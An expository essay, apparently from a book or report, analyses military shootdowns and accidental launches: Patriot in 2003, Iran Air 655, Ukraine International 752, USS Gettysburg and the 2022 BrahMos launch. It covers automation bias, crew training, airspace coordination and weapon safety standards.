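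Army tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks before the 2003 friendly-fire losses. Later software upgrades had not fully solved the problem, and the test findings had not reached the training courses or operating procedures. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes but never tested whether they could, so an assurance case would have included a main claim with no evidence behind it.

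The training made the assumption less likely to be true. Crews practised air battles by repeating fixed routines, much as they practised setting up the equipment. In this way, a crew could become fast and confident without having to decide whether a track was wrong. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. According to Hawley, the prevailing culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

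The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions in the control vans and command posts. Hawley calls the result automation bias, which laboratory experiments have also found, but he places much of the responsibility on designers, trainers and commanders. The British inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but their training had not focused on Iraqi weapons or on recognising false alarms.

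The Army came out of the Gulf War very confident in Patriot, although scientists disputed how many Scuds it had hit and there were anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews. Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about the dangers of automated air defence in an unpublished 1992 paper and failed to persuade it. But the Defense Science Board, which finished its investigation before Hawley's team reported, also concluded that operators needed more control and that their training had taught them to trust the software.

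Hawley thinks such losses will always be possible and calls them "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when a complex system has many unexpected interactions. *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot losses as one of four cases, argues that this theory neglects how the military buys software. Contractors often write it with little input from the soldiers who will use it, and decisions made decades earlier can contribute to an accident. Hawley's evidence supports this argument more than the idea that the losses were inevitable. The Army knew about the misclassifications before the war and could have told the crews and tested whether they could catch the errors.

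### Who answered for it

The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, saying he had enough information to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Central Command eventually said no disciplinary action was warranted.

White's widow, Akiko, sued Raytheon in 2007 (Reuters, *Woman Sues Raytheon Over Iraq Friendly Fire Death*, 2007). She alleged that Patriot had misidentified friendly aircraft with alarming frequency and that Raytheon had known this before her husband died.

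Raytheon replied that the Army had known and accepted the limits of Patriot's target identification, and that the operators could have prevented the accident by following procedure. It said the tactical director had apparently fired without calling up more data about the target, and that he and others had then failed to notice the target's evasive action or order the missile to destroy itself. It also argued that White might not have switched on his IFF. Raytheon made these arguments in its own defense, and no court ruled on them.

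The secretary of the Army said a trial would expose military secrets about Patriot's identification software and rules of engagement. On 17 December 2008 the judge, Richard Stearns, dismissed the case. He accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing secrets. Raytheon had claimed that the Army set acceptable limits for misidentification. If so, those limits were in effect a target level of safety for friendly pilots, but they are still not public.

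### Repairs and later tests

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that phase of the war. According to Hawley, the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot launch in 2017. This means a person must approve each launch, but a ballistic missile may arrive before the authorisation does. Events in 2003 did not test this risk because Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

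In Britain, the commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way its IFF could fail. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, which had performed badly in training exercises for years, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also called for better data links, and for software, displays and training that gave operators more control.

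The Army then developed a software package called PDB-6 and tested it with a new fire coordination centre at battalion level, modelled on the command centres of Navy cruisers. The centre was meant to move decisions from two people in a van to a larger team with a better view of the airspace. In the 2006 test, crews still mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft, and the lost tracks and broken network links that had contributed to the wartime losses were still common.

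These results partly reflected the crews' preparation, since they had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. But the Army Evaluation Center also concluded that operators needed more preparation for PDB-6 than the Army's current training standard provided. Hawley says the request to release the software mostly ignored these problems.

By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions and had begun to include incidents like those of 2003 in training. Students learned how to question the computer's classification of a track. However, courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews met situations they had not practised.

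## Three shootdowns decided by people: 1988, 2020 and 2024

In 2003 Patriot's software mislabelled friendly aircraft, and its crews accepted the labels. A crew can also shoot down an airliner when its computer has the right data, as the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes did in 1988. In 2020 an Iranian missile crew relied on a radar picture that pointed the wrong way, and in 2024 the crew of USS Gettysburg relied on identification equipment that kept failing. A person chose to fire in the 1988, 2020 and 2024 shootdowns.

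### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf to Dubai. The US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby. About seven minutes after the cruiser's radar first detected the airliner, two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people aboard.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers that track many objects at once and guide missiles towards them. Aegis recorded the radar data and many of the crew's button presses, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, could compare the recordings with the crew's memories. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and his superiors' comments. The table gives times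 in UTC and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | Aegis data | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, sending a civil transponder code | Labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Broadcasts the first warning |
| 6:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civil code only | Reports a military code and an F-14 fighter |
| 6:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles; one officer suggests an airliner |
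| 6:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Captain holds fire; some sailors recall a descent from about this point |
| 6:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports a descent |
| 6:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | Captain turns the firing key |
| 6:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | First missile leaves |
| 6:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | First missile hits |

The label "assumed enemy" came from a standing order that covered every aircraft taking off from Iran. The report of an F-14 came from an IFF reply. Military aircraft can answer in Mode II, while airliners answer in Mode III. One operator saw a Mode II code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. But his panel queried only a region that he had to move by hand, and he had set it over Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. Aegis received only the civil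 code from the airliner.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the petty officer who kept the air picture up to date, even though his own console showed the altitude rising. He repeated them in every gap on the voice circuit because he feared that the gunboats were distracting the officers. Three other sailors supported him, but it is unclear whether they had reached that view independently. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced that a fighter is attacking rejects or misreads data that don't fit.

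A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The airliner was track 4474 until another American ship, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131 and Aegis adopted that number. Three minutes later, a British ship's data link gave 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. A Vincennes operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 6:52, when that track's speed was 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 360 knots, but crew members later remembered 445 or 450. The mix-up might explain the wrong speed, but not why people thought the airliner was descending.

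The displays made the mistake harder to notice. The captain and his senior officers watched four large screens that could show a track's position, course and speed but not its current altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout at each console, so anyone who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing had to look at least twice. The 20-mile-wide airway appeared as a single line, so an airliner three or four miles from the centre could look off course while flying well inside the airway.

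### What the captain believed

Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible air threat. He spent most of that time watching the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and loose equipment onto the floor. He had received warnings of an attack over the American holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas.

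The captain's crew told him that an F-14 was speeding up, descending towards the ship and ignoring warnings. He already had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the aircraft was not sending out radar signals that would confirm an attack. But Iran's air-launched Maverick missiles could reach 13 miles, and the ship's defences became less effective inside 10.

The American ships broadcast five warnings on the military emergency frequency and four on the civil one. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a weak second-hand source, ICAO's inquiry found that the calls went out on the wrong frequency and addressed a non-existent Iranian F-14. Fogarty's timeline supports this for some of the military broadcasts. Vincennes's civil broadcasts addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course and speed, so the pilots might not have realised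 the ship meant them. The last civil warning, from Sides, apparently included their transponder code, which they would have recognised. It came at most about a minute before Rogers turned the key.

The captain of Sides saw the same aircraft and judged it harmless. That judgement was easier for him because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship, but he also considered its lack of radar signals and what an F-14 could do to a ship. Some of his crew had identified it as an airliner, and one observer remembered people shouting about it. The inquiry's timeline records no message to Vincennes passing on the captain's judgement.

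### Did the wrong altitude matter?

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude error probably did not change the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computers' data.

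Crowe's argument is weaker than it first appears, because he also pointed out that an attacker might send a civil code or hide in an air corridor. Each point is true by itself, but together they mean that the airliner could have done almost nothing to appear harmless.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what this reasoning misses. Suppose an attack and an airliner seem equally likely at first. Airliners on this route nearly always climb steadily, send a civil code and stay in the corridor. Suppose an attacker would do these things one time in five, one time in two and one time in two. If the three are independent, the odds of an attack become

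1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/20,

or 20 to one in favour of an airliner. An attacker disguised as an airliner might do all three together, so the real odds would be less favourable. Even so, several weak clues can add up to a strong one, and the false report of a descent removed the strongest of the three.

### Who answered for Iran Air 655

Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was flying fast and diving outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, but concluded that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that one officer was criticized for not adequately verifying the information he gave the captain.

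Crist had given one officer an administrative censure. The defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, withdrew it after Crowe argued that such a letter was meant to be private and could not stay that way after the publicity (US Department of Defense). President Reagan agreed with Carlucci's actions, according to a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988).

Crowe placed most of the blame on Iran, for starting the gunfight and allowing an airliner to fly into it. The inquiry also found that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the fight. In 1996 Iran and the United States settled the case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice.

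Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a senior officer to confirm important reports before the captain acted on them. Both changes would have addressed this mistake directly, but they would have helped less in Tehran in 2020, where the display itself was wrong.

### Ukraine International Flight 752

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases that American forces used, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack, so the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces, placed mobile missile launchers around Tehran. One was a Tor, a vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. Just after 6:14 a.m. it fired at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had left Tehran's international airport for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard.

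Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021. Three months later, the Government of Canada published *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a forensic team that used public videos, Iran's reports and classified intelligence. The dead included 55 Canadian citizens and 30 permanent residents of Canada. The team found no reason to doubt the times Iran gave but rejected much of Iran's explanation. The times below are local.

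| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00 | Military begins approving each departure |
| 4:54 | Tor crew moves the launcher, according to Iran |
| 5:00 to 5:39 | Four other airliners take off |
| 5:55 | Flight 752 receives clearance to start its engines |
| 6:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 6:13:56 | Tor operator classifies it as a threat |
| 6:14:19 | Operator tries to report it to his command, according to Iran |
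| 6:14:39 | Operator fires the first missile |
| 6:14:56 | Missile explodes near the aircraft |
| 6:15:09 | Operator fires the second missile |
| 6:18:23 | Aircraft crashes |

The crew had moved the launcher only about 100 metres, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. After a move, the crew must tell the system which way is north. Iran's investigators concluded that the crew set north wrong by 105 degrees. Their earlier factual report put the error at 107 degrees, according to DW.

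Such an error turns the whole picture. The airport was roughly southeast of the launcher, a compass bearing of 135 degrees, and the airliner flew roughly northwest, on a heading of 315 degrees. Adding 105 to each gives

- apparent position: 135 + 105 = 240 degrees, or west-southwest
- apparent heading: 315 + 105 = 420, which is the same as 60 degrees, or east-northeast.

An airliner leaving Tehran would therefore have looked like something coming from the direction of Iraq, where an American attack might begin. This agrees with the Canadian team's account that the operator mistook a westbound jet for an eastbound cruise missile.

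The rotation would not have changed the target's distance, speed or height, so the radar should still have shown it climbing. A cruise missile close to its target normally flies low. But according to Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned every unit. No American attack came, so those reports were false.

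### The message that never arrived

Iran's procedure required the operator to get approval from a coordination centre before firing. According to Iran, he tried to report the target, but the centre's recordings contain no such message. He fired 20 seconds later. Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but Iran's timeline shows that he fired 43 seconds after classifying the target.

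The Canadian government's team could not confirm that the operator had tried to call the centre. It found no evidence of jamming and thought either the network or the people at the centre might have been overloaded. It had no information to contradict the claim that he lacked permission to fire.

However, the team argued that his commanders should have discovered the misalignment much earlier. Four airliners took off after the reported move at 4:54, and on the rotated display they would all have appeared to come from the southwest. If the operator had asked about any of them, his commanders could have compared the position he reported with the aircraft's real position.

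Iran says the launcher was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off. If so, the operator may not have seen those four departures. The Canadian team found this unlikely, because Iran had put its air defences on the highest alert. Even if Iran's account is correct, the crew missed an obvious check. Before switching from standby, they could have asked for the position of one known aircraft and looked for it on the display.

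### Who may close airspace

Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, each country is responsible for keeping civil flights in its airspace safe, including from its own forces. It may close that airspace. Other governments can only tell their own airlines not to use it, as the FAA did for American carriers at 3:40 that morning. The FAA's notice did not go to Ukraine's airlines. An airline can also cancel a flight, but it cannot judge a danger that only the local military knows about.

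No country can close airspace over the high seas. Armed forces there can publish warnings, as the US Navy did in the Gulf before 1988, but airlines are free to keep flying.

Civil controllers and air defence have to share information in both directions. Controllers should give the military each flight's plan, transponder code, departure time and radar position, and the military should pass these to the crews who might shoot. The military should tell the civil authorities which airspace has become dangerous, so that those authorities can reroute flights and issue a NOTAM, the standard notice to pilots and airlines. Under ICAO guidance, these notices should go out early enough for pilots and airlines to plan a route around the danger. If there is no time for that, controllers can hold departures on the ground.

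Iran's military had sometimes told the tower at Bandar Abbas about fighting nearby, but it gave no such warning before Iran Air 655 left in 1988. The shootdown of the flight led ICAO to write guidance on military activities that endanger civil aircraft.

In 2020 Iran had a joint civil-military centre inside Tehran's air traffic control centre. AINonline's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that just over two hours before the shootdown, the military told controllers that every departure needed military clearance. Flight 752's request took about three minutes to go through, and the approval came 19 minutes before the operator classified the aircraft as a threat. The approval could protect the flight only if somebody then told the operator when and where an airliner would appear, and Iran has not shown that anyone did.

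### A risk that Iran called low

Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying an airliner as "very high" near the Iraqi border, "high" on four routes in the west and "low" for departures from Tehran. It argued that controllers would have too little time to move aircraft out of the west if the United States attacked. The Canadian team replied that an attack on Tehran would have been just as hard to predict. Iran had also placed launchers near the airport, presumably because it expected an attack there.

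Controllers began clearing the four western routes at about 5:15, three hours after Iran's missile attack. The first official notice of any restriction appeared at 9:19, and Iran issued no notice for Tehran. Nine airliners, including Flight 752, left the airport between the missile attack and the shootdown. Holding them until morning would have inconvenienced passengers and disrupted later flights, but these problems were small compared with the risk.

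After the shootdown, the military repeated its assessment, this time including the operator's errors, and again found that Flight 752 had been safe to depart. The rating stayed the same even after the accident it was supposed to prevent, so it is hard to see what evidence could have changed it.

### Who answered for Flight 752

Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. Bulldozers were clearing the crash site within hours, before foreign investigators could examine it properly. After Iran admitted the shootdown, its investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their remit. Canada complained that Iran's final report made "no attempt to answer critical questions", according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). By mid-2021 an Iranian military prosecutor had announced indictments against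 ten people, without naming them.

The Canadian government was seeking reparations from Iran, and outsiders cannot check its classified evidence. Its estimate of how often the operator spoke to his commanders is also an inference. But its strongest criticisms rest on facts that Iran published, such as the size of the misalignment and the decision to keep Tehran's airspace open.

### USS Gettysburg

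Gettysburg is a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes and also uses Aegis. On the night of 21 December 2024 it was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets that evening, and the Houthis had fired drones and cruise missiles in return. As two F/A-18 Super Hornets came back to land on the carrier, Gettysburg's crew mistook them for cruise missiles and fired at both.

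The first jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. Both men survived. The second crew switched on their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The timeline is in UTC and comes from Air Force Times, except for the radar restriction, which comes from The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

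| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | Truman launches its strikes |
| About 6 to 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft, is down |
| Later that evening | Commanders reassign more strike jets to defend the ships, which surprises Gettysburg's captain |
| Until shortly before 11:25 | Gettysburg limits its radar coverage while its helicopter lands |
| 11:25 to 11:26 | Gettysburg fires two missiles; a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
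| About 11:30 | The strike group's watch captain has still not ordered a cease-fire |

Gettysburg's crew had labelled both jets "unknown" instead of "friendly" and thought that all the carrier's aircraft had landed. The ship's IFF had been failing for weeks, and it sometimes showed old replies or did not match a reply to the right track. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble, so several sources that normally back each other up were unreliable on the same night.

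The most dangerous fault was that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF was not working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a friendly jet fails to answer a working IFF system once in 100 queries, while a cruise missile never answers. The lack of an answer then multiplies the odds that the contact is a missile rather than a friendly jet by 100. If the system is broken, neither answers, so the lack of an answer doesn't help tell them apart. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still treat it as nearly conclusive evidence of a missile.

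The Navy found IFF software problems across its Aegis ships, not only on Gettysburg. It says it has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in the system. It also began 15 training initiatives.

Training was a problem because Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the whole group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. It had rejoined the carrier three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning that day's strikes. An official in the group said it had never had the chance to learn what did not work and try something else.

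### Two captains, two standards

The investigators judged the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. They accepted that some of the causes were beyond the control of the captain, Justin Hodges, but found that he could have understood and reduced the effects of the equipment faults and his crew's lack of skill. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025 and has not said what action it took against others. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the group's total risk.

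U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists as causes too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that others on the ship did not intervene firmly enough. This short official summary does not mention the IFF or the data link, so anyone who read nothing else would probably conclude that better training was enough.

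The Navy treated Rogers very differently in 1988, partly because it applied another test. Crowe asked whether Rogers's decision to fire was prudent "given what was in his mind at the time". The 2025 investigation compared the decision of the captain in the 2024 shootdown with all the information available to him. Rogers might well have failed that test too, since consoles a few feet away showed the correct altitude. The later test is harsh on captains in combat, but it gives them a reason to find out before a battle which information they can trust.

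In March 2026 the US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, and press reports blame a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. Unless a final inquiry finds a different cause, the case is weak evidence about automation.

### Checks that fitted the time

| | Vincennes | Tor at Tehran | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the crew believed | A fighter was diving to attack | A cruise missile was coming from the southwest | Houthi cruise missiles were approaching |
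| State of the data | Altitude and civil code right | Direction wrong by about 105 degrees | IFF and data link unreliable |
| Check in the last minute | Read the altitude from a console | Hold fire until command answers | Ask the carrier which jets are still airborne |
| Check made in advance | Show climb or descent on the large screens | Find a known aircraft on the display | Tell the crew that IFF is failing |

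On Vincennes, a senior officer needed only a few seconds to read the altitude twice. Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Rogers could also have waited a little longer. The aircraft was about 12 miles away and covering 6.4 miles a minute, so it would have taken about 19 seconds to reach the 10-mile point where his defences became less effective.

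The Tor operator could not have realigned his launcher in 43 seconds, but he could have held fire, as his orders required. The expected-deaths formula used earlier for Patriot supports that rule. If a real missile would have killed 50 people, firing at a possible airliner with 176 aboard would save lives on average only if he was more than 78% sure it was a missile. That much confidence was hard to justify near a working airport with no answer from command.

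A lock that kept a launcher from firing without a code from headquarters would enforce the rule, but armies hesitate to install such locks because an enemy who cut the communications could disable every launcher at once. Checking the alignment beforehand has no such drawback. A cheap receiver for airliners' ADS-B broadcasts would have helped by showing an aircraft at the same distance as the "missile" but in a different direction. An enemy can fake these broadcasts, so they cannot prove that an aircraft is friendly, but a mismatch with several airliners would still reveal a rotated display.

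Even without IFF or Link 16, Gettysburg's crew could have asked the carrier by voice which jets had not yet landed. The two attacks were about a minute apart, so an immediate cease-fire order might have prevented the second, which the jet's crew narrowly escaped. Some calls to cease fire went out, but people on Gettysburg ignored or did not hear them.

Automating the decision to fire would not reliably have prevented any of these shootdowns. The Tor would have had the same rotated picture, and Gettysburg the same faulty IFF. Vincennes is the best case for automation, because its crew believed a colleague over a correct display, the opposite of automation bias. But Aegis could not distinguish an Airbus from a fighter. If it had been set to fire at any "assumed enemy" that kept approaching and ignored warnings, it would also have fired at Iran Air 655.

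## The accidental BrahMos launch of 2022

On 9 March 2022, an Indian Air Force crew accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile during an inspection. It flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but injuring nobody. The crews of Vincennes, the Tor and Gettysburg, by contrast, meant to fire but misidentified their targets.

The missile was a BrahMos, a supersonic weapon that India developed with Russia. War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* suggested that no nuclear power had before accidentally launched a missile onto another's territory. There may be one precedent, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) notes that a Soviet missile apparently went off course and landed in China in 1986.

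### The connectors

India's explanation changed. Its first statement, two days after the launch, blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). On 15 March the defence minister told parliament only that the release had happened during maintenance and inspection, which officers and analysts took as a hint of human error (The Wire, 2022). In August the air force said three officers had deviated from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them (TRT World's *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan*).

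More detail emerged when one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. According to The Economic Times, the air force replied that a mobile launcher loaded with missiles was about to move by road as part of the inspection. "Combat connectors" still joined the missiles to a junction box, although the convoy commander should have made sure they were disconnected before the move. The inquiry found that the combat crew knew about the connectors and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching" the missile, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*.

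These findings do not explain why the commander launched the missile. An Indian newspaper reported a "simulation exercise" gone wrong, which is plausible because rehearsing a launch is harmless with the connectors off. But if the crew knew the connectors were on, they must either have expected something else to stop the missile or not have thought about it.

Sharma alleged that two other officers had ignored safety messages on the screen and a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force called his accusations against the more senior officer baseless. It also rejected his claim that he could not have prevented the launch, saying he was inside the launcher and saw what the operations officer was doing. No court martial tested these accounts. The government considered one "inexpedient" because the case was sensitive and had attracted international interest, according to Scroll.in's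 *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*.

### Less than seven minutes on radar

Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 18:43:43 local time, near Sirsa in India. It was 104 kilometres from the border, at 40,000 feet and flying faster than Mach 2.5, according to a military briefing reported in Dawn (2022). It flew southwest for 70 to 80 kilometres, turned right, crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed at 18:50:29.

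Some of Pakistan's figures are hard to reconcile. The briefing gave a speed of Mach 2.5 to 3, but a missile that covers 124 kilometres in 3 minutes and 44 seconds averages about 2,000 kilometres per hour, or roughly Mach 1.9 at that height. The missile may have slowed towards the end, or the tracking may have been inaccurate. Indian officials disputed Pakistan's map of the flight path.

The two countries also disagree about the launch site. Indian officials placed it near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from Sirsa, but *Pakistan reiterates its concern on India’s irresponsible firing of BrahMos supersonic missile* (2023), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names Suratgarh. The Federation of American Scientists favours Ambala because a known BrahMos base is nearby. If the missile took off there, it would have flown for three or four minutes before Pakistan detected it, and India would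 have had six or seven minutes to give a warning before it crossed the border.

Airliners were also at risk. The missile passed close to Qatari, Saudi and Indian flights on the Indian side of the border, and Pakistan said it also endangered three flights on the Pakistani side. India had issued no NOTAM, because nobody had planned a launch. TCAS could not have warned the pilots about a missile without a transponder. At Mach 3 the missile would have covered about 50 kilometres a minute, so a controller who saw it on radar would have had very little time to redirect any aircraft.

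### Two days of silence

India said nothing publicly until 11 March, after Pakistan's military had briefed the press. Pakistani officials said India had not used the military hotline. Under a 1991 agreement, each country must promptly investigate any accidental violation of the other's airspace and inform the other's air force headquarters of the results "without delay".

War on the Rocks offers two possible reasons for India's silence: India may have hoped Pakistan wouldn't notice, or it may not have known where the missile had gone. The second fits the minister's statement, quoted by Rediff (2022), that India "later learnt" where it had landed. Even without knowing the landing point, India could have told Pakistan within minutes that the launch was an accident and that no attack was under way.

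Pakistan reportedly grounded all military and civil aircraft for nearly six hours and kept frontline bases on alert until 14 March. The U.S. Institute of Peace cites reports that Pakistan prepared a retaliatory strike but held back. Had the launch happened during a crisis like that of 2019, when the two air forces attacked each other's territory, Pakistan might have acted before it knew that the missile had done little damage.

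Pakistan demanded a joint investigation, which India did not accept. In *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that "individual human error" could not explain away systemic faults. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, went further and argued that the launch could not have been an accident because Sharma had called the missile a "live weapon". That argument is weak because "live" describes the missile, not the crew's intent. According to the Stimson Center, Pakistan's own military did not attribute intent to India.

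The ministry's complaint about systemic faults is much stronger, although Pakistan had an obvious interest in making it. India had a reason to prefer to blame human error, since it had just agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million. Even if every finding against the three officers is correct, the launcher's design allowed one missed disconnection and one wrong action to send a missile across a border.

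### Safeguards before launch

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, ranks ways to deal with a hazard. The best is to eliminate it through design. If that isn't possible, engineers should change the design to reduce the risk, then add safety devices, then warnings. Procedures and training come last because they depend on people remembering them. India does not have to follow this standard, but the ranking shows the weakness at the launcher, where disconnecting the cables was a procedure and the messages Sharma described were warnings.

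Physically disconnecting a missile is a very strong safeguard because a launch signal cannot cross a gap in the circuit, but someone has to remember to do it. An interlock reduces this dependence on memory by blocking one action until another condition is met. For example, it could prevent a launcher from entering inspection mode while any missile is connected. Indian defence sources said that someone would have had to bypass the missile's mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes. If so, several safeguards existed, but the crew could get past all of them in one session.

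A mechanical hold can work even when the electrical safeguards fail. In 1985, a Pershing 2 missile misfired during maintenance in Germany but stayed clamped to its launcher. The US Army said this was because the missile was not in a firing configuration.

Arming the warhead is a separate step from launching the missile. The warhead's safety device must sense at least two independent signs of a real launch, such as sustained acceleration and then distance travelled. A fall from a truck might produce a brief acceleration, but not the flight that follows a launch. The usual requirement is that this protection fail less than once in a million times before launch.

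Showing with 95% confidence that the whole device meets that standard would take about three million trials without a failure. If the device has two independent locks, each allowed to fail once in a thousand times, about 3,000 trials of each lock without a failure would be enough. But this works only if no single problem, such as corrosion or an assembly mistake, can disable both locks.

Pakistan's military called the missile "certainly unarmed", while India's inquiry called it a "combat missile". It is unclear whether the missile had no live warhead or had one that never armed. Even without an explosion, a missile that size can kill people where it lands.

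### Stopping a missile in flight

Missiles on test flights usually carry a flight termination system. A safety officer tracks the missile and, if it leaves the approved area, sends a coded signal that shuts down its engine or breaks it up. Some systems do this automatically.

The BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism, and Pakistan asked India about this after the accident (Dawn). Operational missiles often lack one for good reasons. An enemy might imitate the self-destruct signal, and a missile flying low soon passes beyond the horizon of a ground transmitter. The equipment also adds weight, takes up space and can destroy a missile by mistake. A system that automatically destroyed any missile crossing a peacetime boundary would not need a radio signal, but crews would have to switch it off reliably in war. If the missile had been destroyed in flight, debris would also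 have fallen on India, since most of the flight was over Indian territory.

One precaution is to give missiles a harmless default target. The United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to aim their long-range missiles at the open ocean, and War on the Rocks suggests that India and Pakistan could use empty desert. An accidental launch could still happen, but it would be much less likely to kill anyone or start a war.

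### How a review board grades the risk

In 1967 a power surge fired a rocket from a parked jet on the American aircraft carrier Forrestal, starting a fire that killed 134 men. Sailors had plugged in the rocket's firing cable early to save time before take-off, and a safety pin that should have blocked the signal was not in place. The US Navy then set up a board, now called the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, to examine weapons independently of the programmes that develop them. Each programme presents its hazard analyses and test results to the board, which can ask for changes before the weapon goes to sea.

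MIL-STD-882E has four grades of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and any hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic. The 2022 accident injured nobody and cost the Indian government about 249 million rupees ($3.3 million), but an unintended launch would still be in the top grade because it could kill someone. The standard grades probability from "frequent" to "improbable", with a separate level for hazards that engineers have eliminated. A catastrophic hazard rated improbable is still a medium risk, and the greater the remaining risk, the more senior the official who must accept it.

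Nobody can estimate the probability of a software fault well enough for this method, so for software the standard replaces probability with a control category based on how much chance there is to intervene. The table shows what the standard requires when a fault could kill someone.

| Control category | What the software does | What engineers must analyse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no chance of a safe intervention | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
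| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives a command that somebody or something else must complete, with independent backups | Requirements, architecture and design |
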